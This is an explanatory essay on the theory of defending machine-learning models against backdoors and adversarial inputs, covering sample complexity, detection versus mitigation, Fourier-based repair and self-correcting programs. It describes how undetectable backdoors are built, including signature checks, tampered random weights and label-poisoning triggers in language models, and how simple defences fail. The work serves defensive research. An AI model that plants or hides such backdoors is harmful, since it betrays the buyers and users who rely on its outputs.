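# When repairing a machine-learning model takes far fewer samples than training it

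## Samples, attacks and the cost of a defence

A machine-learning model is a function that a training procedure builds from examples. It takes an input, such as a tax return, and gives an answer, such as "fraudulent" or "honest". A buyer can easily measure its average accuracy on ordinary inputs, but this does not reveal two dangers. The company that trained the model may have hidden unwanted behaviour in it, and an outsider may find the rare inputs on which even an honestly trained model gives wrong answers. Theoretical computer scientists study defences against both, and try to prove how much data and computation a defence needs.

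A defender can nearly always collect new examples, discard the suspect model and train another. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) conclude from this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a repair is worthwhile only if it uses far fewer resources than training from scratch. The question is what a defender can achieve within that limit.

### Samples and error

Theorists usually judge how demanding a defence is by the number of samples it needs. A sample is one labelled example (x, y), which the learner draws at random from the true data distribution D. The error of a model f is the probability that f gives an invalid answer to a fresh input from D. An input has exactly one valid answer in a classification task but many in a generative task, such as replying to a prompt. To cover both, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser,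 2025) defines validity with a function h, where h(x, y) is 0 if y is a valid answer to x and 1 if it is not. The error is then err(f) = Pr[h(x, f(x)) = 1].

Samples are drawn at random, and an unlucky draw can mislead any learner. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, introduced by Leslie Valiant in 1984, therefore requires the learner to produce a model with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of samples with which some learner can meet this requirement.

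One example is learning a threshold function, where the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, all equally likely, and the true label of x is 1 if x is at least some unknown number k, and 0 otherwise. A learner draws m samples, finds the largest one with label 0 and adds one to get k′. The learned model outputs 1 from k′ upwards, so it is wrong only on inputs from k′ to k − 1, and its error is (k − k′)/2ⁿ. The error exceeds ε only if all m samples miss the fraction ε of inputs just below k. The chance of that is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm), and this bound falls to δ once m reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. About 460 samples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence.

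Far fewer samples are not enough to locate the true boundary, k. A random sample of size m leaves a gap around k, between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. The gap covers roughly 2/m of the range on average, and any value of k inside it fits the data.

The number of samples needed also grows roughly as 1/ε for much richer classes of functions. It depends too on the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in all 2ᵈ possible ways. Thresholds have d = 1, since they can give a single input either label but can never label the smaller of two inputs 1 and the larger 0. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the two standard bounds. A learner that picks any function in the class consistent with its samples succeeds with a constant times (1/ε)(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) samples, and every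 learner needs at least a constant times d/ε + (1/ε) log(1/δ). Hanneke closed the logarithmic gap between these bounds with a more elaborate learner. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) states the result in terms of error: m samples can bring the error down to the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/m, so halving the error takes about twice the data.

These bounds hold in the realizable case, where some function in the class produces every label. In the agnostic case, the class may contain no function that fits every label, and the dependence on ε worsens from 1/ε to 1/ε². *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) traces the history of both cases.

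### The dishonest trainer and the outsider

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a tax office that buys a model that screens returns with 90% accuracy. The seller may have built in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. Or the seller may charge tax evaders for a tiny edit, such as writing a street address differently, that changes the model's output from "fraud" to "no fraud". Such hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Their definition is deliberately broad. Many functions have error at most ε₀, and a backdoor is any procedure an attacker uses to select one of them with ill intent.

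In the threshold task with n = 20, there are 1,048,576 inputs, so a seller who has promised an error of 1% can choose the model's answers to more than 10,000 of them. The buyer can check the promised error with on the order of 1/ε₀² samples, but the check does not identify those inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient test can find.

An outsider can attack a model without the trainer's help. Suppose the honest threshold learner above publishes its model. The attacker reads k′ off the model and submits it as an input. The model outputs 1, but the true label is 0 unless the learner found k exactly, which happens about once in 2,300 runs with 460 samples and a million inputs. So anyone can find a weak point in a model with 1% error without drawing any samples.

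The defender has different resources in the two attacks. A buyer doesn't know how the model was made and has only the samples they can get. An honest trainer under attack from outside knows how the model was made and may have kept some data private. Gluch and Goldwasser use this difference to explain why their impossibility result for detection is compatible with the repairs that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found. Retraining is also less certain to work against an outsider, because an input that fools one model may also fool its replacement.

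### Train, publish, attack, answer

For the outsider's attack, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, in a 2026 version of the theory, set up a game between an attacker and a defender. Chance first picks D and h from a range of possibilities known to both sides, just as k might be a uniformly random number in the threshold task. (PAC learning in its usual form is stricter, and demands success on every distribution.) Then the game has four steps:

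1. The defender draws K samples and trains a model f. The defender also prepares a rule R for flagging suspicious inputs and a private string, which may contain the training samples.
2. The defender publishes f and R but keeps the private string.
3. The attacker studies f and R, draws samples up to a separate limit, and sends an input x.
4. The defender returns an answer y and a flag, 1 for "suspicious" and 0 otherwise. Some defenders may draw further samples before they answer, again up to a separate limit.

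In the general definition, the attacker may send a batch of inputs, but a single input is enough to follow the argument. Each party also has a limit on computation.

The game would be pointless if the defender's budget allowed K more samples at the last step, because the defender could then retrain for every input. It is interesting when training takes most of the data, and the attack and the answer take far less.

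Gluch and Goldwasser observe that the defender could draw the extra samples during training and store them in the private string, as long as the published model does not use them and the attacker never sees them. They still count these samples as part of the answering step, because in practice fresh data do arrive after training.

Four conditions turn the game into definitions. For a single input they read as follows:

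- Correctness: the published model is accurate on ordinary inputs. Pr[err(f) < ε] ≥ 1 − δ.
- Completeness: the answers at the last step are valid on ordinary inputs too. Pr[h(x, y) = 0] ≥ 1 − δ, with x from D.
- Robustness: the attacker's input seldom receives an invalid answer. Pr[h(x, y) = 1] < s, with x from the attacker.
- Distinguishability: the rule flags the attacker's inputs and ordinary inputs at different rates. The average of |Pr[R = 1 on the attacker's input] − Pr[R = 1 on an ordinary input]| over training runs is at least c.

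An adversarial defence always answers y = f(x), using the model f that the attacker has already inspected. It must satisfy correctness and, against every attacker within the limits, either robustness or distinguishability. An active adversarial defence computes y after x arrives, using the private string and any fresh samples, and must also satisfy completeness. Both use the same kind of flagging rule, so their procedures differ only in how they produce y.

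In Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss's adversarial defence for the threshold task, the defender keeps the training samples in the private string and flags x whenever one threshold consistent with those samples labels x as 0 and another labels it as 1. The flagged inputs form a gap around the boundary that contains all of the model's mistakes, so any input that fools the model is flagged, however much computing power the attacker has. An attacker who fools the model half the time is therefore flagged at least half the time, while ordinary inputs are flagged with probability at most 2ε + δ, which is 3% if ε and δ are both 1%. The learner now needs about 530 samples instead of 460, because the samples must come close to the boundary on both sides.

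Distinguishability is a weak requirement in one respect. The rule only has to flag attacks and ordinary inputs at different rates, and Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss acknowledge that there is no limit on how often it may flag ordinary inputs. Even a rule that flagged ordinary inputs more often than attacks would qualify. A positive result is therefore less useful than it sounds, and an impossibility result is more impressive.

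### Detection and mitigation

Detection means marking an input or a model as attacked, without providing a better answer. Mitigation means producing a correct or safe answer despite the attack, even if nobody notices it. Goldwasser and colleagues use an analogy from the cryptographer Or Zamir. People cannot see the germs on their hands, but washing removes them and does no harm if there were none.

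In the threshold task, detection needs no samples beyond those used for training, but mitigation is harder. A user whose input falls in the gap gets a warning instead of a label. To determine the label of k′ from evidence, the defender needs a new sample that lands between k′ and k. After 460 training samples, 21 more (about the square root of 460) would include such a sample in only about 4% of runs.

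The 2025 version of the theory defined defence by detection and defence by mitigation. The 2026 version renamed them adversarial defence and active adversarial defence, and changed their definitions. The 2025 detector ran after the attack and could draw its own samples before deciding whether to flag x. In 2026 the defender fixes the rule, and the private string that completes it, before the attacker moves. This tightens the budget more than it limits what a detector can do, since a detector could have drawn its samples early and stored them. The 2025 definition also limited false alarms through a "completeness" requirement that ordinary inputs pass unflagged with probability at least 1 − δ, which the 2026 definition does not include. A mitigator in 2025 could decide after the attack to raise a flag instead of giving a valid answer, whereas an active defence in 2026 has to flag with the rule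 it published.

### Samples, queries and running time

A defender can query a suspect model as well as draw samples, and queries use no labelled data. In the threshold task with a million inputs, the defender can recover an honest model's threshold with 20 queries and no samples by asking for the label at the midpoint, keeping the half in which the label changes, and repeating. A dishonest seller can defeat this search by planting one wrong answer at the midpoint, which makes the model wrong on just one input in a million. The defender therefore has to choose queries that the seller cannot predict.

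A repair method that saves samples does not necessarily save running time, or vice versa. Learning a linear function of n variables from scratch takes a number of samples proportional to n. Goldwasser and colleagues' basic method for repairing a single answer of such a model uses no samples and a number of queries that does not depend on n, but its running time still grows with n. For Boolean functions of degree log n, they claim a saving in running time. The standard learning algorithm takes about n^(log n) steps, while their repair takes a number of steps polynomial in n and still draws some samples.

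### What a separation has to prove

To prove a separation between repair and training, we need an upper bound for repair, meaning a procedure that provably works within a stated budget, and a lower bound for training, meaning a proof that no procedure can train the model within that budget. Both bounds exist for linear functions, which no algorithm can learn from fewer than order n samples. For functions of degree log n, the lower bound is a conjecture. Learning theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions from random samples, but someone might still find one that removes the advantage of repair.

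The alternative to repair is training a new model if the trainer is dishonest, but if the attacker is an outsider, it is an adversarial defence, which consists of a model and a rule that the defender fixes in advance with the same K samples. Proving the upper bound requires one active defence that withstands every attacker within the limits. Proving the lower bound requires showing that every possible adversarial defence has an attacker, preferably one that needs few resources, whose input the defence neither answers correctly nor flags at an unusual rate. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove both bounds for an artificial generative task in which about √K fresh samples are enough for the active defence. Their lower bound assumes that certain cryptographic tools are secure, since a defender with unlimited computing power could break the encryption that makes the attacker's input look ordinary.

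## Removing a backdoor from a whole model, and when this cannot beat retraining

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient test can recognise certain backdoors. Buyers therefore can't rely on identifying and refusing backdoored models, and a defence against these backdoors has to repair a model without knowing whether anything is wrong with it. Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues published repairs of this kind, with proofs. Some correct one prediction at a time, while another replaces the whole model. The whole-model repair can save a great deal of computing time, but its proof doesn't establish that it saves samples.

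### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The simplest undetectable backdoor uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The attacker takes an ordinary classifier, such as one that approves bank loans, and adds a signature check alongside it. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. On nearly every input the check fails and the classifier's output is unchanged. When the signature is valid, the attacker's chosen output replaces the classifier's. An applicant who pays the attacker learns which low-order digits of the form to change so that those digits become a valid signature for the rest of the form.

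A tester without the key cannot find any input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. But someone who reads the code may notice the signature check.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also hid a backdoor from testers who have all the weights and the training data. It works in a network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are drawn at random and never trained. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the answer. Telling the doctored random numbers from genuine ones is as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, a problem whose difficulty much of post-quantum cryptography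 relies on. However, the vector is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover it by subtraction.

This backdoor is also weaker than it looks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the key can efficiently do better than one who has it. Their own construction avoids this problem. It applies to deeper networks whose first layer is a frozen matrix of random Gaussian numbers that compresses the input. The trainer picks a secret vector z of +1s and −1s and draws the matrix so that it maps z almost to zero. Any input x then produces nearly the same output as x + z. In tests with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, the matrix shrank z to a length of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best vector that three search algorithms found without the secret shrank only to 0.03.

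Theorists measure how well such a backdoor is hidden by the total variation distance between the distributions of doctored and honest networks, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, this distance is about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. When m is far smaller than n, even a tester with unlimited computing power does hardly better than guessing.

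In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) inserted a provably undetectable backdoor into pretrained image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine configurations, and three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 over guessing. The researchers recommend that future work prioritise defences that neutralise backdoors without first identifying them.

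Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that the obvious defence of this type, a little more training, can leave a backdoor intact. An attacker can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function and does not change at all under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. The researchers also analysed a defence that averages the model's answers over random changes to the input. It removes backdoors that work through changes much smaller than the random ones, but an attacker who knows the size of the random changes can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

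### What counts as a repaired model

If nobody can see a backdoor, nobody can inspect a model to confirm that it has gone. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore define success by comparison. For each data distribution D, the defender fixes a "canonical" distribution of clean models, which does not depend on the suspect model. It could be the output of an honest training run, or a random choice among all models with low error. The repair procedure draws samples from D, queries the suspect model f̃ and outputs a new model g. For every f̃ with error at most ε₀, it has to meet two conditions:

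- Security: the total variation distance between the distribution of g and the canonical distribution is at most μ(s).
- Accuracy: g has error at most ε₁, except with probability at most μ(s).

Here s is a number the defender chooses, and μ(s) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/s. The attacker may supply any f̃ with error at most ε₀, but the choice makes almost no difference to the output. Differential privacy uses the same reasoning. A person can safely contribute data to a calculation if its output would be almost the same without that person's data.

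Resembling an honest model is not enough to meet the security condition. The backdoored networks of Bogdanov and colleagues are, as a group, statistically close to honest ones, yet a repair procedure that returned them unchanged would not meet the condition. The definition fixes the backdoored model f̃ and considers only the randomness of the repair, so if the procedure returns f̃ unchanged, the backdoor always remains.

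The definition does not guarantee the true label on any particular input. The repaired model may still be wrong on a fraction ε₁ of inputs, although the seller had no influence over which ones. The definition also does not protect against an outsider who later searches g for mistakes, as anyone could with the published threshold.

The guarantee requires that f̃ has error at most ε₀ and that D belongs to the family of distributions for which the defender designed the repair. The buyer can check the first condition from samples before starting. Efficient tests for the second exist for some families, such as distributions whose labels are nearly linear, under certain assumptions. In general, the buyer has to assume the second condition holds, and if it doesn't, the repair may not be secure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues regard this as the only security assumption, because D comes from nature,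 not from the attacker.

Whole-model repair covers only a narrow family of problems. The inputs must be strings of n bits, with every string equally likely, which is far from true of real tax returns. The labels must also be close to a function with a simple Fourier expansion.

### Fourier coefficients of a yes-or-no function

We write each input bit and the model's answer f(x) as +1 or −1. For a set S of positions, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the values x_i at those positions, so it is +1 when an even number of them are −1. The Fourier coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. This is the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with the parity minus the fraction on which they differ. The function f(x) equals the sum of f̂(S)χ_S(x) over all 2ⁿ sets S.

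By Parseval's identity, the squares of the coefficients of a ±1-valued function add up to 1, so at most 1/τ² coefficients can have an absolute value of at least τ. A function is τ-heavy if every non-zero coefficient is at least τ in absolute value. A function's degree is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. A function that depends on only d of the n bits, called a d-junta, has degree at most d, and so does a decision tree of depth d. Any ±1-valued function of degree d ≥ 1 is τ-heavy with τ = 2^(1−d).

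Suppose that inputs have 20 bits and that the true label is the majority vote of the first three. This is a 3-junta with four non-zero coefficients:

h(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Suppose the seller supplies a model f̃ that computes this majority but reverses the answer whenever bits 4 to 13 match a secret ten-bit pattern. The pattern occurs in one input in 1,024, so f̃ is 99.9% accurate. The backdoor lowers the four large Fourier coefficients from 0.5 to about 0.499 in absolute value and adds 4,092 new ones, each about 0.001 in absolute value.

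### The repair, step by step

The defender removes this backdoor in three steps, without looking for it:

1. Search f̃ for large Fourier coefficients, using queries. The search has to list every set with a coefficient of at least 2τ/3 and no set with a coefficient below τ/2. The values of the coefficients play no further part.
2. Draw m fresh samples (x, y) and, for each listed set S, compute the average of y·χ_S(x). This estimates the coefficient from the true labels.
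3. Add up the estimated coefficients times their parities, and output the sign of the sum.

The first step is the hard one, because there are 2ⁿ sets to consider. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found an efficient search in 1989, for use in cryptography. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes it as finding every parity that agrees with a function on noticeably more than half of all inputs. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) describes it in terms of error correction. A parity's complete table of values is a codeword of the Hadamard code, and the search decodes a corrupted copy of it. When the true function is a parity, a suspect model is such a corrupted copy.

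One version of the search starts with all 2ⁿ sets in one bucket. It splits the bucket into the sets that contain position 1 and those that do not, estimates the sum of squared coefficients in each half, and discards any half whose sum is too small to include a large coefficient. It then splits the remaining buckets on position 2, and so on until each bucket contains one set. The number of remaining buckets stays small at each stage because of Parseval's identity.

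Queries are necessary for estimating the sum in a bucket. After k splits, a bucket contains the sets that have some particular part A in common among the first k positions. Its sum of squares is the average of

f̃(y, z) · f̃(y′, z) · χ_A(y) · χ_A(y′),

where y and y′ are two independent random settings of the first k bits and z is a random setting of the rest. So the defender needs the model's answers on pairs of inputs that share the same z. Early in the search z is nearly the whole input, and random samples hardly ever contain such a pair.

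In the majority example, two buckets survive the first split and four survive each later one, so the search makes 150 estimates to cover more than a million sets. The squares of the 4,092 coefficients that the backdoor created add up to only 0.004, too little to make any bucket survive. The remaining sets are {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2, 3}, and the secret pattern is gone.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its mean. By this bound, 214 fresh samples put all four estimates within ¼ of their true values with 99% confidence, so the estimated sum is off by less than 1 on every input. The exact sum is always +1 or −1, so the estimated sum always has the right sign, including on the 1,024 inputs with the secret pattern. The same method would remove the signature backdoor if the true function were heavy, because validly signed inputs are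 so rare that they hardly affect any coefficient.

### Why the attacker's choice makes no difference

The proof uses the gap between zero and τ. Let h be a τ-heavy ±1-valued function. Suppose h and the suspect model f̃ each disagree with the labels on at most a fraction ε₀ of inputs, which allows for some noise in the labels. For ±1 values, the average squared difference is four times the rate of disagreement, so f̃ and h are each within a root-mean-square distance of 2√ε₀ from the labels, and within 4√ε₀ of each other. By Parseval's identity, each coefficient of f̃ differs from the corresponding coefficient of h by at most 4√ε₀.

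The theorem requires ε₀ ≤ (τ/12)², which makes the distance at most τ/3. A coefficient of h that is at least τ remains at least 2τ/3 in f̃, and a zero coefficient grows to at most τ/3, below the cutoff of τ/2. So whatever f̃ the attacker supplied, the search returns exactly the sets on which h has non-zero coefficients, except with negligible probability. The new model depends only on this list and on fresh samples, and the attacker controls neither. The canonical distribution is the distribution of models the same procedure would produce if it queried h instead of f̃.

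The second step makes fresh estimates because the attacker can shift every large coefficient a little. A defender who copied the values from f̃ would copy those shifts.

For a final error of at most ε₁, the number of samples is of order

(s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − 4ε₀)).

The number of bits n does not appear in this formula, though τ can depend on n. The number of queries is polynomial in n, 1/τ and s. The formula holds only when ε₁ > 4ε₀, so the guaranteed limit on error after the repair is more than four times the error allowed before it. The buyer gives up some average accuracy in exchange for the assurance that nobody chose where the errors are.

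Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain why the method needs such an accurate model. Suppose the true function has two coefficients of exactly τ, and the attacker may supply any model with an average squared error of τ². The attacker can then delete either coefficient. The search cannot find a coefficient that is missing from the model, so the attacker controls which one the repaired model lacks. Repairing models with this much error would take a different idea.

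The requirement is strict even for fairly simple functions. With 128 bits and degree 7 (log₂ 128), τ is 1/64 and the suspect model must be wrong on fewer than two inputs in a million. The tax office's model with 90% accuracy would not meet the requirement for any value of τ.

### A saving in time, but perhaps not in samples

The alternative to this repair is the low-degree algorithm, which Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan published in 1989. As *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains, it estimates every low-degree Fourier coefficient from random samples and combines them into a polynomial, whose sign gives the label. With 128 bits and degree 7, there are about 100 billion such coefficients, while the Goldreich-Levin search needs to keep at most 16,384 buckets at a time. This is why the repair saves time at degree log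 n, though that saving still depends on the conjecture that no fast learner exists.

The low-degree algorithm in its original form needs many samples because it keeps all its estimates, and their small errors accumulate. Alexandros Eskenazis and Paata Ivanisvili showed that almost the same algorithm can learn functions of fixed degree from far fewer samples. *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) attributes the improvement to one addition, the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality, which makes it safe to discard small estimates. Discarding them is even easier for heavy functions, because no true coefficient lies between zero and τ.

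A learner willing to spend more computing time can exploit this without any model to query. In the majority example, there are 1,351 sets of at most three positions, and the same 400 or so samples can be used to estimate all their coefficients to within ¼, with 99% confidence. The learner keeps those above ¼ in absolute value, adds them up and takes the sign, which gives the true function exactly. The repair used 214 samples for its estimates, but the theorem also requires the suspect model to have an error of at most 1 in 576. Checking that with 95% confidence takes at least 1,700 samples, even if the model makes no mistakes on them.

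The comparison gives the same result with 128 bits and degree 7. If the labels contain no noise, a learner that works through all 100 billion coefficients can recover the function from about a million samples. Confirming that the suspect model is accurate enough for the repair takes at least 1.8 million samples. The repair therefore helps a defender who has plenty of labelled data but little computing time. There is no proof that it helps a defender who is short of labelled data, who could do better by training slowly from scratch.

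### Where queries cannot replace training

The repair depends on special assumptions about D, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some such assumption is unavoidable. They use a theorem that Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 about learners that must succeed on every distribution of inputs, even when no function in the class fits the labels perfectly. Such learners do not learn any faster when they can query the true labelling function.

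A second learner can simulate a learner A that uses queries by drawing a large sample from D and running A as if the sample were the whole distribution. When A queries an input in the sample, the second learner looks up its label. Inputs outside the sample have probability zero under this substitute distribution, so the second learner can give them any label. A then produces a function that is accurate on the sample. If the sample is large enough for the class of functions, the function is also accurate on D. For a class with VC dimension d, a sample of size of order (d log(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough.

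To apply this to repairs, suppose the seller is honest and the suspect model is the true labelling function. A repair that works for every distribution is then a learner that can query the true function, and Feldman's argument converts it into a learner that needs no model and runs almost as fast. This limits the repair's running time but does not show that it needs many labelled samples, because the argument uses as many samples as ordinary training requires, however few the repair would have used.

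The argument does not apply to a repair that works only when all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, since the small world contains only a tiny fraction of them. Queries can help a lot in that case. For example, cryptographers widely assume that no efficient algorithm can learn a parity from random samples with noisy labels, but the Goldreich-Levin algorithm finds the parity efficiently by querying a noisy copy of it.

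Even with uniform inputs, queries help only if the labels have some structure. Suppose that nature tosses a coin for each of the 2ⁿ inputs to choose its label. A repair that draws k samples and makes q queries learns at most k + q labels, and on all other inputs it can only guess. A learner with no model to query could draw 2(k + q) samples instead. Some inputs will come up more than once, but the expected number of different inputs in T draws is

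2ⁿ(1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^T),

which is at least T/2 as long as T is no more than 2ⁿ. So the learner expects to see at least k + q different inputs and can do as well as the repair. This is the lower bound of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, for k and q up to a quarter of 2ⁿ: a repair with k samples and q queries yields a learner with O(k + q) samples. With 20 bits, a repair that uses 1,000 samples and 50,000 queries knows under 5% of the labels and is wrong on nearly half of all inputs. A learner with 102,000 samples would know about 9%.

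This bound counts queries and samples equally, whereas a defender may have unlimited queries and hardly any labelled data. It also uses only the accuracy condition, with an honest model. The security condition gives a stronger limit. An attacker can flip the model's answer at an input x that the samples miss. This changes the error by just one part in 2ⁿ, so a secure repair must produce almost the same distribution of outputs with or without the flip. The repaired model's answer at x therefore cannot depend noticeably on the original model's answer there, and the labels of other inputs reveal nothing about the label of x. A calculation along these lines shows that with k samples, the repaired model has an expected error of at least about ½ − k/2ⁿ, no matter how many queries the defender makes. To bring the error down to 10%, the defender needs at least 40% as many samples as there are possible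 inputs.

### Defenders who can read the weights

All the 2024 repairs treat the suspect model as a black box, querying it without reading its code or weights. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether a defender could do better by reading the code or weights, or at least by knowing that the model is a neural network of a certain design. This is unlikely to help with the coin-toss labels, since the security argument above applies to any information about the model. For functions with some structure, access to the weights might still help. Paul Christiano and colleagues found a limit for defenders who can read the code, under stronger cryptographic assumptions and a different definition of defence.

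A later result favours such defenders. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. Any training procedure that teaches the model to recognise a secret class of trigger inputs from labelled examples is itself a learner for the trigger rule. A defender who knows the procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it too, and will get a rule about as accurate as the one in the model. An attacker cannot plant a rule this way if it is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn.

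Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction both improved with more examples. Both stayed at chance level when the key was random enough to make reconstruction a hard cryptographic problem.

The result does not cover the backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, in which the attacker builds the rule into the program directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. It also requires inputs already identified as triggers, which in practice come from attempts to break the model or from investigating a past attack. The defender gets the trigger rule, which can help block further attacks but does not repair the model.

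## Repairing one prediction at a time

A tax office that needs the right answer for one return can correct that prediction without rebuilding its whole model. Goldwasser and colleagues also designed repairs, called local mitigators, that take a single input x*, query the suspect model at other inputs, and work out the answer at x* from the outputs. Their local mitigator for linear functions uses no labelled samples, so it provably saves samples, unlike the repair based on Fourier coefficients. But it works only if the suspect model is extremely accurate on ordinary inputs.

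### Programs that correct themselves

The idea comes from research in the 1980s and 1990s on faulty software. Suppose a program P should add and subtract whole numbers modulo N, so results wrap round to 0 when they reach N, but P is wrong on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u and calls P three times: to compute x + u, to compute y − u, and to add the two results. The u cancels out, so if all three calls are correct, the answer is x + y.

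Each call has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. That is worse than calling P once, but the errors now depend on u as well as on x and y. The user can therefore repeat the procedure with new values of u and take the most common answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 920 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong majority to 1%, even for a pair x and y that P always adds incorrectly.

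This version works only because the errors are scattered at random. Its first call always includes x, so a malicious programmer can make P wrong whenever the first number is x. That corrupts only one input in N, yet every repetition fails.

A secure corrector has to randomise the entire input. For example, if P is supposed to multiply its input by a fixed number k modulo N, the user can pick a random r and compute P(x + r) − P(r). This two-call program appears in *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024). Whatever x is, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to N − 1. An attacker who corrupts a fraction ε of the inputs therefore makes the result wrong with probability at most 2ε, whichever inputs they choose. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) gives the same bound, up to a constant, for linear functions of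 bit strings.

Functions that allow this are called random self-reducible. In the definition that Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024) use in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, there are rules that turn x and a random r into queries u₁, …, u_k, and a formula p such that

f(x) = p(x, r, f(u₁), …, f(u_k)).

For every fixed x, each query must be uniformly distributed on its own, but the queries may depend on one another. In the multiplication example, either query determines the other. This dependence doesn't affect the 2ε bound, which is the sum of the chances of an error in each call.

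Richard Lipton showed in 1989 that polynomials of degree d over a finite field have this property with d + 1 queries. The user picks a random direction r and queries the program at x + r, x + 2r and so on up to x + (d + 1)r. Along this line the polynomial has only one variable, so d + 1 values determine it everywhere on the line, including at x.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced random self-reducibility in 1984 to show that an encryption scheme is hard to break on average if its underlying problem is hard in the worst case. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994) applied it to numerical programs in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, combining each corrector with a test that the program has to pass first (Warmbrand, 2003, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*). *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton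 and colleagues, 1991) covers polynomials and approximate answers.

The software researchers worried mostly about accidental errors, but the 2ε bound also holds for errors an adversary planted, and a backdoor consists of such errors. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues' main idea was to apply self-correction to machine-learning models.

### Why real numbers are harder

Many models work with real numbers, not whole numbers modulo N. Suppose an input has n real-valued features, inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded region, and the true label is a linear function h(x) = a·x + b. If b = 0, then h(u) + h(x* − u) = h(x*) for every u, so a defender might try adding the model's answers at u and x* − u for a random u.

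The point u is an ordinary input, but x* − u may not be. If inputs come from the unit ball in 1,000 dimensions and x* is on its surface, x* − u falls inside the ball with probability below 10⁻⁶². The model's measured accuracy guarantees nothing about its answers outside the ball.

Staying inside the region isn't enough either. If the region is convex, the midpoint of x* and u is always inside it, and h(x*) equals twice the value at the midpoint minus h(u). But the midpoints fill only a half-size copy of the region containing x*, with 2⁻ⁿ of the region's volume. A dishonest seller who wants to control the answer at x* can corrupt the model on that whole copy while hardly changing its average accuracy.

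Arora, Kelman and Meir (2024) discuss this difficulty in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, for the related problem of testing whether a function is linear. Noah Fleming and Yuichi Yoshida dealt with it in 2020 by correcting the function inside a small ball around the origin, where suitable queries have almost the right distribution, and then scaling up the result. This is good enough for a test but would not protect a buyer, because in high dimensions a seller can also corrupt a small ball with almost no loss of accuracy.

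### Two points on a line through the target

The defender needs query points that are related to x* but are distributed like ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues obtain two such points as follows:

1. Draw x uniformly from the region.
2. Follow the ray from x* through x until it reaches the boundary, and let t be its length.
3. Choose a distance r′ between 0 and t with probability density n(r′)ⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ, and let x′ be the point on the ray at that distance from x*.

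In a narrow cone around the ray, the cross-section at distance r from x* is proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, so the distance from x* to a uniformly random point in the cone has density proportional to rⁿ⁻¹. The first point x has this distribution along its ray. The third step draws a second distance from the same distribution, so x′ is also uniform over the region.

If x* is the centre of the unit ball, the correct density gives the distance along the ray a Beta(n, 1) distribution, so the chance that it is at most r is rⁿ. In 1,000 dimensions, half of all points are more than 0.9993 from the centre. Choosing the distance uniformly at random would be a mistake, because it would put half of the points within ½ of the centre, where only 2⁻ⁿ of the volume lies.

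Along the ray, h depends only on the distance from x*, and its graph is a straight line. If r and r′ are the distances of x and x′, the defender can extend the line back to distance 0:

y = (r·f(x′) − r′·f(x)) / (r − r′).

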